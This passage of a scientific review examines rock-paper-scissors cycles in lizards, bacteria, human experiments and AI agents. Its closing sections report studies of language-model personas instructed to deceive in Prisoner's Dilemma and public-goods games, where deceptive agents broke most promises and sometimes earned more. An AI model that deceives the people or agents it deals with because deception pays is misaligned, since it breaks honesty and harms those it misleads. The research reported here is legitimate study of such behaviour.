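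These estimates assume that three gene variants determine the three colours. Corl, Guzman and colleagues (2026), in *The genetics, evolution, and maintenance of a biological rock-paper-scissors game*, found only two, near a gene that affects pigments and the production of several hormones and neurotransmitters. All 44 orange males they tested had two copies of the orange variant, while 42 of 45 blue males and 16 of 20 yellow males had at least one copy of the blue variant. No genetic difference in this region distinguished yellow males from blue ones. Corl and colleagues propose that a male with the blue variant becomes a yellow sneaker if he cannot get a territory and a blue guard if he can. Earlier field workers had seen some yellow males turn blue late in the breeding season, usually when a territory became free.

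Fourteen years of counts support this explanation. Blue and yellow males tended to be common in the same years, and both were rare when orange males were common. In a population that moved from nearly all orange to nearly all yellow to nearly all blue, each type would instead peak while the other two were rare.

The new genetics also makes yellow males hard to lose, because as long as the blue variant survives, some of its carriers will fail to get territories and become sneakers. If a fixed proportion of carriers did so, the frequency of the blue variant would be enough to describe the whole population. A system with one variable cannot cycle in continuous time. With yearly generations it can oscillate, and one version of Corl and colleagues' model, in which the proportion of yellow males varies, has cycles of six generations. The cycles observed in the field last about five years, whereas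 those of the three-variant model last 44 generations.

Corl and colleagues then added chance to their models and simulated populations of 100 lizards for 1,000 generations. The three-variant model lost a variant in 91 percent of runs. The two-variant model lost one in 3 percent of runs when 40 percent of blue-variant carriers became yellow, and in none when that percentage adjusted to the current number of orange males. So the flexible development of some males may do more than the loop to keep the lizards diverse.

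### Populations that lost a type

The three colours of side-blotched lizards are millions of years old and still widespread, but some populations no longer have all three. Corl and colleagues report that the species has lost the full set eight times. UC Santa Cruz (2010) describes the earlier study behind this finding, in which Corl led a comparison of populations across the species' range.

Lizard populations can persist after losing types. According to Science 2.0, two subspecies descend from populations with three types but now have only one. The study it describes also found support for the idea that the remaining lizards evolve rapidly after a loss because they no longer face the rivals they had adapted to.

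Accounts differ on whether two types can coexist. Sinervo told Quanta Magazine that he had seen places with one colour or three but never just two, because one always replaced the other. Science 2.0, however, mentions populations with one or two types. If one of any two types always displaces the other, as Sinervo described, the single-type states are saddles, as in rock-paper-scissors. Friedman and colleagues' estimates instead imply that any two types could coexist.

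These losses may have causes other than an attracting cycle. In a small population, chance can eliminate a type even when the payoffs favour coexistence. Conditions may also change so that one type always does best, and Friedman and colleagues find that climate explains why some populations have a single type. To tell these causes apart, researchers would need records of how the frequencies of the types swung before a loss. No such records exist for the losses that Corl and colleagues infer from relationships between populations.

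### How common loops of competitors are

Competition is non-transitive, or forms a loop, when A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Ecologists disagree about how often this happens in nature. In a Quanta Magazine article, Daniel Maynard considers it very common because no species can be good at everything, while Daniel Stouffer points out that biologists have documented relatively few cases in the wild.

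Some of the disagreement comes from how non-transitivity is defined. *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous* reports that growth advantages in some trios of bacterial strains differ by around 20 percentage points from what subtraction predicts. The paper calls every such difference non-transitivity, but few of them may involve a loop. Suppose A has a 50-point advantage over C, and B has a 10-point advantage over C. Subtraction predicts that A has a 40-point advantage over B. If the measured advantage is only 20 points, the prediction is wrong, but A still beats both B and C, so there is no loop.

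Some loops also arise by chance. If every contest had a random winner, a quarter of all trios would form loops. *Modular Molecular Weaponry Plays a Key Role in Competition* describes contests between strains of the cholera bacterium from a single pond. Most pairs of incompatible strains were evenly matched, and about a quarter had a clear winner. The researchers found one loop of four strains. If clear wins were this common but the winners were random, we would expect one or two such loops among the 13 or so strains. One strain beat seven others and lost to none, so the strains also formed a partial hierarchy. The evenly matched pairs may preserve more diversity than the loop, since neither strain displaces the other.

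A colour polymorphism is not evidence of a loop either. The lizard studies led biologists to look for similar strategies in other species, but *No evidence for differential sociosexual behavior and space use* found no evidence that the colour types of the European common wall lizard differ in these ways. According to the editor's summary of Corl and colleagues' paper, Uller and colleagues found that a recently emerged type of European wall lizard has upset a balance among three colours that had lasted about a million years.

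Soliveres and colleagues (2015) concluded that non-transitive competition is widespread among plants and maintains the number of species. Godoy and colleagues (2017) concluded that it is uncommon among annual plants and does not help them coexist unless pairs of species also have different niches. Higgins and colleagues provide similar counterevidence from soil bacteria.

Godoy and colleagues' second conclusion agrees with the theory. When species differ in their niches, each limits its own growth more than it limits its rivals'. Suppose this adds δ to every invasion rate in a game with gains of 1 and losses of 2. Gains become 1 + δ and losses 2 − δ, so the mixture becomes an attractor once δ exceeds 0.5. If δ exceeds 2, every species can invade every other and the loop disappears. Niche differences can therefore preserve diversity with or without a loop, but a loop alone preserves it only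 if gains are large enough relative to losses.

Tests of isolated pairs may miss non-transitive competition. For example, colicin producers may need to be common to beat sensitive bacteria, so the result can depend on each strain's starting share. Larger communities may also behave differently from trios. Stefano Allesina told Quanta Magazine that adding species to his simulations made each species less likely to go extinct. Both points are reasons not to judge a whole community by its pairs or trios, though neither shows that loops are common in nature.

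### Looking for longer stays and deeper lows

As a population approaches an attracting heteroclinic cycle, counts would show each strategy dominating for longer at each turn and the others falling to lower numbers. *The value of a prophage-borne defense system in phage–phage competition*, a simulation study from September 2026, includes an example of the first trend. It models three viruses that can lie dormant inside bacteria, each protecting its host against one of the other two. The oscillations die away if bacteria that carry two of the viruses grow almost as fast as those with one, but if they grow much more slowly, the oscillations stay large and their period increases.

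None of the experiments or field studies above has shown both trends. In the flasks and on most of Liao and colleagues' plates, two strains disappeared before the community completed one circuit. The strains in the mice changed many times, but the 1 percent detection limit hid the depth of the lows. Kirkup and Riley also analysed the order of the changes rather than the lengths of the stays.

The lizard record is long enough to show whether the circuits lengthen, and it suggests that they do not. If losses exceeded gains by only 10 percent, each circuit would eventually take about a third longer than the one before. Successive circuits of 5, 6.7 and 8.9 years would take up most of the record from 1990 to 2013. Friedman and colleagues instead describe regular oscillations of four to five years.

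A regular period could come from a limit cycle or from chance disturbances around an attracting mixture. In Friedman and colleagues' full model, random variation is as large as if only about 34 males bred each year. The share of a type expected to make up one third of the population would typically differ from that by about 8 percentage points, which may be enough to sustain oscillations that would otherwise die away.

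Bacteria offer a better chance of finding an attracting cycle, provided that losses exceed gains only slightly. If losses were twice as large as gains, even a population of ten million cells would lose a strain within a few stays. If losses were 10 percent larger than gains and the first low were 1 percent of the population, the lows would take about 13 stays, or just over four circuits, to approach a single cell. An experimenter would need to count very rare cells and prevent both migration and mutation. Mutation may be harder to prevent, because resistant mutants appeared among the sensitive bacteria within a week in the 2002 experiment. Such mutants would keep reintroducing the resistant strain and could stop the stays from lengthening.

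## Experiments with people and AI agents

In a laboratory game the experimenter sets the payoffs, so we can calculate in advance whether the replicator equation predicts an attracting cycle. If it does, the population should swing more widely over time and stay longer near each single-strategy state. But people can choose an option that nobody else is using instead of imitating one another, so a strategy that disappears in one round may return in the next.

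### Optional public goods

Semmann, Krambeck and Milinski (2003), in *Volunteering leads to rock-paper-scissors dynamics in a public goods game*, tested the loop from contributors to free riders to abstainers and back. *Human Cooperative Behavior* (Semmann, 2003) describes the experiment in detail. The players were 280 biology students in 20 groups of 14. In each round a computer picked six members of the group. Each could take a fixed €1.25 or join the public goods game, where they could contribute €1.25 or nothing. The experimenters multiplied the contributions by 3.6 and divided the total equally among everyone who joined.

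The groups played 57 rounds, but in the first seven the screen showed invented decisions. Some groups saw mostly abstainers, some mostly contributors and some mostly free riders. In round eight, the first with real results on the screen, the most common choice in each case was the next strategy in the loop. Over the next 50 rounds, when one strategy replaced another as the most common, the new one was the predicted strategy significantly more often than the alternative.

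For this game the model predicts closed orbits, not an attracting cycle, because the multiplier is above 2. At the model's coexistence equilibrium, 42 percent of players abstain and 38 percent of the participants contribute. In the experiment, these figures were 33 percent and about 43 percent. The model also predicts that contributors, free riders and abstainers all earn an average of €1.25 per round. Contributors earned €1.32, which was not significantly different, but free riders earned significantly more, at €1.46.

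The average shares barely changed during the last 30 rounds, but the groups were at different stages of the loop, so their swings would cancel in the average even if they were widening. Semmann's analysis establishes the order of the changes but not whether the swings stayed the same size.

Six decisions per round are also too few to show whether a strategy has been lost. If six people choose among three options at random, at least one option is missing in about a quarter of rounds.

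### Rock-paper-scissors in continuous time

In *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*, Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2013) measured the size of the swings directly. They ran 11 sessions, each with eight people and 25 three-minute periods. Each player's payoff depended on the average choice in the group. A coloured triangle on the screen showed what every possible mixture would currently earn, so players could see the value of strategies that nobody was using.

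The main comparison was between two games with the same coexistence equilibrium of 25 percent rock, 25 percent paper and 50 percent scissors.

| | Payoff for a tie | Gains b₁, b₂, b₃ | Losses a₁, a₂, a₃ | Prediction of the replicator equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable game | 36 | 60, 60, 30 | 12, 12, 6 | the mixture attracts |
| Unstable game | 60 | 12, 12, 6 | 60, 60, 30 | the heteroclinic cycle attracts |

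In the unstable game, the product of the losses is 125 times the product of the gains, so each stay near a corner should eventually be 125 times as long as the previous stay there. Near the equilibrium the eigenvalues are 6 ± 15.6i, so a small departure should grow about elevenfold per circuit. In the stable game it should shrink by the same factor. These predictions do not depend on how quickly people react, because a change of speed affects the rates of growth and rotation equally.

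Cason and colleagues varied how players could change their strategies. In the continuous treatments, players could change their mixture at any time, and it moved either instantly or slowly, taking ten seconds to go from one corner of the triangle to another. In the discrete treatments, each period had 20 rounds, and players chose either a mixture or a single strategy. Cason and colleagues counted circuits by drawing a line from the equilibrium to the edge of the triangle and recording each time the group's average mixture crossed it.

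| Adjustment | Game | Crossings per period in the predicted direction | Crossings in the other direction | Mean squared distance from equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| continuous, slow | stable | 9.3 | 0.9 | 0.014 |
| | unstable | 8.3 | 0.0 | 0.044 |
| continuous, instant | stable | 24.1 | 5.8 | 0.039 |
| | unstable | 30.3 | 1.9 | 0.112 |
| discrete, mixtures | stable | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.048 |
| | unstable | 1.8 | 0.3 | 0.089 |
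| discrete, single strategies | stable | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.093 |
| | unstable | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.129 |

Play did not spiral outwards to the boundary. The squared distance from the equilibrium is 0.875 at the all-rock and all-paper corners and 0.375 at the all-scissors corner, so a population near the heteroclinic cycle would average at least 0.375. The largest value in the experiment was about a third of that. In the continuous treatments, the swings were smaller in the last period than in the first in 22 of 24 five-period blocks.

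The timing does not fit an attracting cycle either. With slow adjustment, groups in the unstable game completed about eight circuits in three minutes. They would have completed far fewer if each stay at a corner had been even ten times as long as the previous stay there.

If play approached an attracting cycle, average earnings would approach the payoff for a tie, which is 60 in the unstable game. Players earned between 48.8 and 50.7 on average, much closer to the 48 they would earn at the equilibrium.

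The swings were still larger in the unstable game than in the stable game under every form of adjustment. Payoffs therefore affected the size of the cycles as expected, although they did not drive groups to the boundary. Cason and colleagues also reversed the loop in a third game, and the groups cycled in the opposite direction.

The best response rule comes closer to these results than the replicator equation does. It predicts that the unstable game approaches the Shapley triangle, where the mean squared distance is 0.187 and average earnings are 51.1. The observed swings were smaller than those of the triangle too. Cason and colleagues explain the difference by supposing that players choose better strategies more often but not always. Under this assumption, the population follows a limit cycle inside the Shapley triangle, and the cycle grows as players choose better strategies more consistently.

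The players' average choices also fit this explanation. In the unstable game with instant adjustment, they averaged 25 percent rock, 32 percent paper and 44 percent scissors, close to the Shapley triangle's average of 24, 31 and 45 percent.

Cycling in the stable game was less expected, because under both rules the swings should die away. Groups were still about 0.1 from the equilibrium in later periods. Cason and colleagues suggest that players changed their choices in steps too large for the population to settle. In the discrete treatment with single strategies, much of the distance may be chance. Eight people choosing independently with the equilibrium probabilities would produce a mean squared distance of 0.078, compared with the observed 0.093.

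### Slight cycling in discrete rounds

Cason and colleagues review two earlier experiments that found no cycles. In one, Hoffman and colleagues had 30 groups of eight people play 100 rounds each. The payoff was −1 for a loss and 0.1, 1 or 3 for a win. Choices were further from the equilibrium than random sampling would explain when a win was worth 0.1, but not when it was worth 1 or 3.

Cason and colleagues found no significant rotation in the stable game when people moved in discrete rounds. *A Comment on "Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game"* (2013) disputes this. It corrects two mistakes in how they counted crossings of a line, tries the line in other positions, and finds significant cycles in all the discrete treatments.

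In *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014) had a better chance of detecting weak cycles because their groups played for much longer. They divided 360 students into 60 groups of six, and each group played 300 rounds. A computer paired the players at random each round, and each player saw only their own result and their opponent's choice.

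Players received 1 for a tie, 0 for a loss and a fixed amount for a win that differed between groups. Subtracting 1 from each payoff makes a tie worth 0, a loss −1 and a win the winning payoff minus 1, so the heteroclinic cycle attracts under the replicator equation if the winning payoff is below 2. Wang and colleagues calculated how far each group's mixture rotated around the equal mixture, subtracting any rotation in the wrong direction.

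| Payoff for a win | Prediction of the replicator equation | Circuits per round, rounds 1–150 | Circuits per round, rounds 151–300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | heteroclinic cycle attracts | 0.026 | 0.036 |
| 2 | closed orbits | 0.019 | 0.034 |
| 4 | mixture attracts | 0.028 | 0.035 |
| 9 | mixture attracts | 0.016 | 0.027 |
| 100 | mixture attracts | 0.012 | 0.023 |

The groups cycled at every payoff, completing a net circuit every 30 to 60 rounds on average. They moved from a slight excess of rock to a slight excess of paper and then of scissors. At a winning payoff of 1.1, the replicator equation predicts that each stay near a single strategy eventually lasts ten times as long as the one before, so rotation should nearly stop. Instead, the groups rotated somewhat faster in the second half of the game than in the first, as they did at the other payoffs.

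Wang and colleagues attribute the cycling to how players responded to their last result. Winners tended to repeat their choice, while losers were more likely to change. If rock is slightly more common than the other choices, paper players win more often and stay with paper, while scissors players lose more often and switch, so paper becomes the most common choice. A model with the measured probabilities of staying and switching predicts 0.035 circuits per round at a winning payoff of 1.1 and 0.017 at 100. The observed averages over all 300 rounds were 0.031 and 0.018.

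In this model the rotation depends on who wins, not directly on how much they win, so it can occur whether or not gains exceed losses. The rotation is therefore not evidence of a heteroclinic cycle.

One group did lose two strategies. With a winning payoff of 1.1, all six players chose rock in every round after round 72. Wang and colleagues left this group out of their analysis. Its players each earned 1 per round, compared with an average of 0.7 if everyone chose at random. A player who switched to paper would have gained only 0.1, so the group may have settled on rock to share the higher payoff from ties. The group reached a corner and stayed there, whereas a population near an attracting cycle would eventually have moved on to paper.

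### Cycles in prices

People also cycle when they choose from a continuous range, such as prices. In *Eigenmanifold in Game*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) reanalysed six versions of pricing experiments. They divided the price range into intervals, treated each interval as a strategy and measured the net movement between every pair of intervals. In one version, most changes were small price cuts in the lower part of the range, but prices occasionally jumped much higher. In another, players mostly raised prices in small steps near the top and occasionally made a large cut.

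Wang, Yao and colleagues then linearised the replicator equation at the coexistence equilibrium and compared the observed movements with the rotations the linearised equation allows. The predicted rotations were significantly related to the data in all six versions, at each of ten levels of detail.

This test cannot show whether the cycles widen. It uses only the pattern of rotation and omits the eigenvalues, which determine whether a departure from equilibrium grows or shrinks. It also averages movements over the whole experiment, so a steady cycle and a widening one could give similar results. The very small p-values from finer price intervals are not strong extra evidence, because dividing the same prices into 100 intervals instead of ten produces more numbers to compare but no new observations.

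### Leagues and rankings of game-playing agents

Cycles became a practical problem for AI developers when programs began to learn games by playing against themselves. A program that trains only against its latest version may learn to beat that version while forgetting how to beat older ones. It can then cycle through the same strategies without getting stronger.

DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached grandmaster level in the computer game StarCraft II in 2019, was trained in a league to keep its agents from cycling through strategies and losing the ability to beat earlier ones. The developers kept copies of earlier agents as opponents and trained other agents to find weaknesses in the main ones. To do well, a main agent had to beat old strategies as well as current ones. Keeping the copies has a similar effect to reintroducing lost strategies, because a strategy remains available even after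 every current agent has stopped using it.

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020), by DeepMind researchers, proposes that such loops occur mostly among players of intermediate skill. It compares a game to a spinning top, with skill as its height and the extent of non-transitive competition as its width. Very weak players lose to almost everyone and very strong players beat almost everyone, so loops are less common at both extremes. Training therefore needs a diverse population of opponents at intermediate skill, but fewer near the top.

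Loops also make it hard to rank agents, because no single order is consistent with all the results. The alpha-Rank method, also from 2019, models a population in which everyone uses the same strategy until a rare mutant appears, which then either takes over or dies out. The method ranks each strategy by the proportion of time that the whole population spends using it. In symmetric rock-paper-scissors, that proportion is one third for each strategy.

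When selection is very strong, alpha-Rank depends only on which strategy wins each contest, and it gives positive scores to exactly the strategies in sink equilibria. It therefore gives rock, paper and scissors equal scores whether the population approaches the mixture or the heteroclinic cycle. The ranking identifies strategies that belong to a loop, but it doesn't show whether a population playing them would stay diverse.

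### Language models as competing strategies

Recent studies treat language models with different instructions as the competing strategies. Researchers typically let the agents play in pairs, measure their average payoffs and use the replicator equation to calculate how the population would change. These changes are not observed, because no agent switches from one set of instructions to another during the experiment.

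Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, used this method to compare three personas of the model Gemma-3-12B in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The neutral persona had no instructions beyond the game. The deceptive persona was instructed to give more weight to its own payoff and was allowed to mislead its opponent. The benevolent persona was instructed to weigh both payoffs equally but defend itself against exploitation. Each pairing played 15 games with messages between the players and 15 without, and each game lasted 30 rounds. In every round, an agent's choice had a 10 percent chance of being reversed.

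The table gives the average payoffs per round that Tirapongprasert and colleagues report. Each invasion rate, in brackets, is the payoff minus what the common persona earns against itself.

| Payoff to | against neutral | against deceptive | against benevolent |
|---|---|---|---|
| neutral | 2.33 (0) | 1.55 (0.10) | 1.84 (−0.06) |
| deceptive | 1.69 (−0.64) | 1.45 (0) | 1.63 (−0.27) |
| benevolent | 2.34 (0.01) | 1.68 (0.23) | 1.90 (0) |

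These payoffs put the three personas in a hierarchy. Benevolent agents can invade both neutral and deceptive ones, neutral agents can invade only deceptive ones, and deceptive agents can invade neither. The benevolent persona earns the most against every persona, so its share grows in any mixture until it takes over. There is therefore no coexistence equilibrium and no heteroclinic cycle.

The printed matrix isn't labeled with its condition, but it probably describes the games with messages. Tirapongprasert and colleagues resampled their games 2,000 times to see how much the outcome depended on chance. With messages, the all-benevolent state was stable in 70 percent of the resampled matrices. Without messages, the all-neutral state was stable in 86 percent, whereas in the printed matrix benevolent agents can invade that state.

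The order of the top two personas is uncertain. Benevolent agents grow at a rate of only 0.01 among neutral ones, so a small error could make that rate negative, and each persona might then resist invasion by the other. A loop would require much larger errors. For example, for deceptive agents to replace benevolent ones, the deceptive agents' payoff against benevolent agents would have to be more than 0.27 higher, and the benevolent agents' payoff against deceptive agents more than 0.23 lower.

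The resampling also gives no sign of a loop in the games without messages. The coexistence equilibrium of a rock-paper-scissors game is never a saddle, but the equilibria that Tirapongprasert and colleagues report inside the triangle are saddles. These appeared in 4.6 percent of the matrices without messages and 0.05 percent of those with messages.

The agents' behaviour helps explain the hierarchy. Deceptive agents broke 84 percent of their promises to cooperate, and their partners responded by defecting. Neutral agents became more forgiving when they could exchange messages. Their probability of cooperating again after both players had defected rose from 9 to 22 percent.

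### The same personas with a public good

Deception was much more successful in a four-player game in which each agent could either harvest apples or clean up pollution. Cleaning earned nothing but kept the apples growing for everyone, so the other agents could not withhold the benefit from an agent that cheated. Tirapongprasert and colleagues placed one agent of each persona among three agents of another and compared their average payoffs per round.

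| Single agent | Three others | With messages: single agent / each other | Without messages: single agent / each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| deceptive | benevolent | 7.13 / 1.38 | 3.76 / 2.14 |
| deceptive | neutral | 7.87 / 1.21 | 3.92 / 2.03 |
| benevolent | deceptive | 0.79 / 3.32 | 1.86 / 2.64 |
| neutral | deceptive | 0.90 / 3.45 | 0.85 / 2.51 |
| benevolent | neutral | 2.17 / 2.07 | 2.03 / 2.45 |
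| neutral | benevolent | 1.50 / 2.39 | 4.03 / 1.72 |

The personas again form no loop, because a deceptive agent earns more than its companions in both conditions, while a benevolent or neutral agent among deceptive ones does not. Messages reverse the ranking of the benevolent and neutral personas, but both still rank below the deceptive one.

These comparisons are not exact invasion rates, because in a large population with few newcomers, most residents would be in groups without a newcomer. We would have to compare the newcomer with those residents rather than with its three companions. Tirapongprasert and colleagues did not apply the replicator equation to this game. The agents also could not abstain, and abstaining is the option that closes the loop in the optional public goods game with people.

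### Agents that write programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, also found no cycling. Their agents, based on the model Kimi-K2, wrote programs to play for them and could read the opponent's previous program before writing a new one. One type aimed only to maximise its payoff, another did so without deception or exploitation, and a third was told to use deception where it helped. Each pairing had ten runs of ten programming rounds.

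Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then put the average payoffs into the replicator equation. In the Coin Game, where players move round a grid and can take each other's coins, the pure payoff maximisers took over from every starting mixture shown. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the all-cooperative and all-deceptive states were both stable, so the outcome depended on the starting shares. Neither game can have a rock-paper-scissors cycle, because that requires all three single-strategy states to be saddles.

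The agents adapted to one another within a run. Only about 10 percent of their later programs showed no response to the opponent's previous one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler over time as agents settled on variants of tit-for-tat. The replicator calculation replaces these measured changes with one average payoff for each pairing, which would have hidden any loop of programs the agents went through during a run.

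### Tournaments with repeated selection

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) let the population change during the experiment instead of calculating its future from a fixed matrix. Each tournament had five phases and 24 agents, which in the main design were two copies each of ten standard strategies and two language models. In each phase, every agent played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against every other agent. Between phases, the more successful types received more copies.

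The agents produced new behaviour in each phase, but the experimenters' rule determined which types spread. They multiplied the number of agents of each type by the square of the ratio of its score to the average over types, then rounded the result. Before a final adjustment to keep the total at 24, a type with two agents dropped to one if its score was more than about 13 percent below average, and a type with one agent disappeared if its score was more than about 29 percent below average.

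This design is poorly suited to observing a heteroclinic cycle. The smallest share a surviving strategy can have is one in 24, or about 4 percent, so a population that came close to the boundary would lose strategies almost immediately. Five phases also leave little time for even one circuit. In one tournament, Google's Gemini eliminated all but one of its rivals. Another tournament reintroduced a randomly moving agent in every phase, but did not reintroduce other types that had died out.
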